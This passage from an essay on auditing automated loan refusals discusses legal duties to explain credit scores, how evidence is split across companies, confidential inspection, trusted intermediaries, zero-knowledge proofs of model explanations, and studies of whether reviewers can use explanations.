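Courts have begun to order calculations that depend on such settings. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes a judgment in which the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each item of data had and what the score would have been without it. For the refused loan, the score "without account age" has at least two values. Dropping the term from the formula lowers the score by 6 points to 53. Replacing the applicant's two years with the average of eight raises it to 77, enough for approval. An auditor can check the bank's answer to such an order only if the record states whether the term was dropped or what value replaced it.

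Keeping other people's records for explanations may create legal problems. Under the GDPR, a bank that collected personal data to train a model has to show that reusing it for explanations is compatible with the original purpose. Bauer and colleagues call this a "compliance trap", since the bank may need the data to give the explanation that the same regulation requires. In their reading, the Bayreuth court assumed that such use is lawful, although it didn't discuss the question.

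The auditor has just recalculated the explanation for this refusal, so the test results matter mainly for findings about the bank's letters in general. The auditor should check that the tests used version 3.2, that the bank set the pass mark beforehand, and that it kept the failures as well as the successes. Without test results, the auditor would have to recalculate a sample of explanations before reporting on the rest.

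Finally, the auditor compares the reasons with the letter and the policy. The letter names account age, which has the largest SHAP value for the recorded reference group, and the policy calls for a refusal at 59 points. If the bank hadn't kept a copy of the policy that applied that day, it could write one afterward to fit the decision. The auditor can use the repayment study to judge whether account age deserves its weight. The loan officer's four minutes help show whether a person really took part in the decision, which determines some of the bank's legal duties.

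The review finds that the bank applied its formula correctly and explained the result accurately, but refused a loan that its own policy would have granted on the true figures. The bank should score this applicant again. Because the record shows where the error came from, the auditor can also ask the bank to look for other applicants whose limits the agency hadn't updated.

### When nobody holds all the evidence

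Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law increasingly settles which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision can depend on several models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, under the control of different companies. In the loan case, the credit agency knows when it last updated the limit. If the bank bought its model, the software company has the training data and the development tests. The bank has the application, the threshold, the policy and the loan officer's notes.

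If the agency overwrites the old limit whenever it receives a new one, and the bank saved only the percentage, then by November neither can show what the March report contained. The applicant can still prove the true figure, but the auditor can't establish whether the agency sent an outdated limit or the bank misread a correct one. The answer helps determine who has to fix the problem and which other decisions it affected.

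The gaps are wider when the bank rents a model over the internet. According to Jankov and Piernot, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or later processing. The provider may update or replace the model, so a system the bank tested in spring can behave differently by autumn. Sometimes no single company controls these changes.

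The bank can close some of the gaps alone by saving the agency's full report and the exact prompt and settings for every decision. To close the rest, it needs contracts, which could require suppliers to keep old versions for as long as the bank keeps records of its decisions, announce updates, log the bank's case number, and give the bank's auditors access. Evidence that a supplier won't share doesn't make the bank's decision auditable. A small bank may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider. It can still use the provider's model for work that nobody will need to reconstruct, but it shouldn't use it to refuse loans.

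### Inspecting a model in confidence

A bank may have good reasons to keep its model secret. Competitors could copy it, and applicants who knew the weights could move debts around just before applying. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or authority inspects the disputed information before any of it is disclosed to the applicant.

How well this works depends on the country. Bauer and colleagues report that Austrian data protection authorities can examine such material without showing it to the applicant. In Germany, by their account, people can enforce the right only in the civil courts, where confidentiality orders keep out third parties but not the opposing party. A German bank that gave the court its formula would therefore also be giving it to the applicant. They also report that SCHUFA, the credit agency in the CJEU's earlier case, has adapted by using only logistic regression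 and boosted trees, offering consumers simplified explanations in an app, and giving full details only to data protection authorities.

Confidential inspection can establish more than any other form of access, because an inspector who can read and run the whole formula may notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. But the result depends on the inspector's expertise, and Bauer and colleagues think courts and authorities frequently lack the expertise to judge whether a given set of attributions is adequate. The applicant also has to trust the inspector's findings without being able to check them.

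### A trusted intermediary

Bauer and colleagues propose an expert institution that would hold banks' models, the necessary training data and the documentation. It would give a refused applicant a local report, with SHAP values and counterfactuals in plain language. It would give supervisors global reports on the most influential inputs and on performance for different demographic groups. Neither applicants nor supervisors would receive the model itself. Most of this work would be automated, and specialists would check difficult cases.

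The institution could be a public agency or a business. An agency could have the power to demand information, but it might be slow and short of experts. A business would depend on fees from the banks whose models it examined. A bank that used one would still have its own duty to explain under the GDPR. If the bank's explanation differed from the business's, the applicant could use that in a claim against the bank, which might make banks reluctant to take part.

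In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026), the same team proposed how regulators could control such firms. The firms would need accreditation before operating, because courts have no settled way to judge the quality of an explanation afterwards. A firm couldn't help a bank design its model and also certify the explanations. Regulators would look more closely at firms that earn most of their fees from a few large clients. Reports to consumers and supervisors would follow standard formats and show which methods the firm chose, and consumers would also be told clearly about the uncertainties. The bank would remain accountable for its decisions.

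The best argument for the proposal is that it stops the bank from choosing a reference group after seeing the results. The intermediary still has to choose one, though. If it always compared people with all applicants, someone with a new account would never learn how they compared with the newcomers the bank approved. The report could include both comparisons with little extra work. A more serious weakness is that the intermediary would explain the copy of the model that the bank deposited, so someone would have to check that the bank wasn't using a different one. The team suggests pilot schemes that would measure, among other things, how quickly reports arrive and how many disputes they resolve.

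### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. The bank first publishes a commitment, a code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank can't later find other weights that match it.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use this technique to prove that a bank ran LIME correctly on a secret model:

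1. The bank commits to its weights and to a secret random number. It also fixes the settings for LIME. The general structure of the model is public.
2. The applicant submits their figures along with another random number. The two numbers together determine the altered copies of the case that LIME will use, so neither side can select convenient ones.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
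4. The applicant's software checks the proof without access to the weights.

Proving every step of LIME in the ordinary way would take too long. For the step that fits LIME's linear model, the bank therefore proves only that the result is very close to the best possible fit, which is easier to check than the fitting process itself.

The researchers tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, using random forests and small neural networks. For the networks, with 300 altered copies of each case, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to make on a server with 64 processors and at most 0.12 seconds to check. The proof file was no larger than 13 kilobytes. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 applications a year would take one such server 104 days. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for the nearest case with a different outcome and explains the model around that case.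 It was more faithful than ordinary LIME in some tests, but a proof took nearly five minutes.

A valid proof rules out two of the tricks that worry Bordt and colleagues, namely using one model for the decision and another for the explanation, and changing LIME's settings to suit the case. It doesn't show that LIME's linear model describes the network well. It also doesn't stop a bank from training a network to give biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. And if the agency's limit is out of date, the bank can still produce a valid proof based on a utilisation of 70%.

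Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, prove the simpler claim that a declared model produced a given credit score from approved data. For a small network trained on German loan records, each proof took about 0.7 seconds. That is about 100,000 times as long as computing the score, but still short enough to be practical for one disputed refusal. Proving only a random 1% of scores cut the average proving time to about 8 milliseconds per score, but if a bank did this, a refused applicant would have a 99% chance of having no proof.

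Their proofs apply to a slightly rounded version of the model. The largest error they cite is 0.1 per cent, which could shift a score of 70 by 0.07 points and would matter only to someone almost exactly at the threshold. A larger problem is that a proof covers the model the bank committed to, and the bank could use a different one for real customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and changed the engine's behaviour. They suggest guarding against this with a tamper-evident log of every input and output, or with secure hardware that identifies the program it is running. *ExpProof* also allows the bank to send the proof with the refusal letter, so that it covers the decision the applicant actually received.

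| Form of access | What it can establish | What the auditor or applicant must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection | Anything in the model and files, including unexpected problems | The inspector's skill, and that the files are complete | Expert time for every case |
| Trusted intermediary | How a deposited model treats one applicant or all of them, by a standard method | The intermediary, and that the bank uses the deposited model | A secure data centre and permanent specialist staff |
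| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced a particular score or explanation | The cryptography and its software | From under a second to several minutes of computing per case |
| Secure hardware | That a particular program ran on a protected part of a chip | The chip's manufacturer | Up to about twice the normal computing time, in tests on image networks |

A zero-knowledge proof can verify only a property that someone specified in advance. It could show that nationality is not among the inputs, but nobody can browse a hidden model and notice an odd rule, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. For the bank's short formula, confidential inspection is cheaper and establishes more. Proofs are more useful to an applicant who has no inspector to rely on, or to an auditor who has already inspected a model and wants to confirm that the bank keeps using it.

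### Auditing the explanations themselves

Even a complete review of one refusal does not show whether the bank explains its decisions well in general. In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) proposed separate audits to assess this, which could lead to a certificate. They argue that no single discipline can carry out such an audit, and they set out questions from four disciplines.

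The technical questions include whether the explanations are faithful, whether they adapt to different recipients, and whether the organisation can justify any accuracy it gave up for explainability, or any explainability it gave up for accuracy. Psychologists would examine whether people can find, understand and use the explanations, and whether they get what they need in their situation. They would also look for explanations that steer people instead of informing them. For instance, a letter that mentions only credit utilisation might be accurate and still encourage the applicant to pay off debts when an outdated credit limit was to blame. Lawyers would check compliance with data protection and other rules. The ethical questions are whether an explanation lets someone take responsibility for the decision, helps to detect discrimination, and gives the affected person enough information to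 contest the decision.

This is a good list of topics, but an auditor couldn't yet pass or fail a bank with it because it has no tests or pass marks. Langer and colleagues leave the concrete procedures to future work. To turn "Do people understand the letter?" into a criterion, someone has to decide which people, what they should be able to do after reading it, and how many must succeed. Leue and colleagues similarly include a goal in their definition of an explanation. If the goal of the letter is to help applicants find wrong data, the bank could plant an error in a sample file and count how many readers notice it.

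A certificate based on weak criteria could be worse than no certificate. Bauer and colleagues warn that compulsory certification can become a mere licence to operate when testing standards are poor. A certificate should also name the version of the model that the assessors examined, since replacing the formula with a neural network would make their results irrelevant.

### Can reviewers use explanations?

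*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) showed legal experts explanations for two refused loans and asked them to answer as a bank's internal legal adviser. The model was a random forest trained on German credit records, with 81.5% accuracy. The researchers approached about 30 specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed the questionnaire, and the team conducted six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

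All nine saw average SHAP values for the whole model and two of three kinds of explanation for the individual decision. The three were SHAP; DiCE, which produces several different counterfactuals; and LORE, which gives one rule that led to the decision and another that would have reversed it.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They learned nothing about the applicant from the average SHAP values, and they clearly considered the individual SHAP values unsuitable for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. A small majority thought DiCE would help someone contest a decision, but most didn't think it would help to check lawfulness. One pointed out that DiCE let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Any method could allow this if the applicant's figures appeared beside the explanation. Only four people had seen LORE,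 and their opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible".

In one of the two cases, the model had wrongly rated the applicant as high-risk, but this made little difference to the experts' answers. One expert said they needed to know how the model worked whatever the result. The participants weren't asked to find the mistake, so the study doesn't show whether they could have. Because it had only nine participants, chosen for their expertise, the study is better evidence of what can go wrong with an explanation than of how common each problem is.

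Controlled experiments can measure more directly whether people detect errors. Bauer and colleagues describe research on explanations and human decisions as having mixed results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone got predictions from equivalent models, but only some could see how the model calculated them. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at anticipating what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a transparent model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

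The other study, *Expl(AI)ned* (2023) by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, tested lay people in an investment game and property professionals who estimated asking prices for German flats. Explanations changed how participants weighed information. Participants tended to learn from explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could survive or even grow.

Neither experiment tested auditors, who have more time and a duty to look for faults. But the New York result suggests that a reviewer who sees more of the model may not catch more errors, even when all the information shown is true.

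### The form of the record

These studies suggest keeping every item in the record but not showing it all at once. The first page should contain the decision, the applicant's figures and their sources, with a warning next to anything unusual or contradictory, such as a credit limit that differs from the one on the applicant's statement. The auditor can then check the facts before seeing the SHAP values, which could make the refusal look reasonable if they are plausible. The auditor could also write down the outcome they expect, and why, before opening the bank's explanation, to guard against simply agreeing with the bank.

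The explanation should come next, in plain words as well as numbers. The legal experts mostly preferred text with charts, and an explanation of the individual case with some account of the whole model. Several also wanted the reasons that justified the decision. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* puts such reasons in a justification layer, built on top of a traceability layer that is tied to the model's internal states. In the loan record, the model version, settings and SHAP values belong to the traceability layer, and the policy and repayment study belong to the justification layer. Auditors need both layers and should be able to tell which one they are reading, so that they don't mistake an accurate calculation for a good reason.

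The full model, the reference records and the test files can go in a lower level that the auditor can open to rerun a result. The applicant would get the opening page and the explanation, but not the files that identify other people or reveal trade secrets.

A bank could test the layout before relying on it. It could plant errors in some old records, such as an outdated limit, the wrong model version or a reference group that doesn't match the SHAP values. It could then give reviewers the same records in different layouts. If they found 12 of 20 errors with one layout and 17 with another, the bank would have some evidence for choosing the second, though it would need more records to be confident. For errors that reviewers miss in every layout, the bank should look for an automatic check, such as comparing the model fingerprint in the log with the stored file's.
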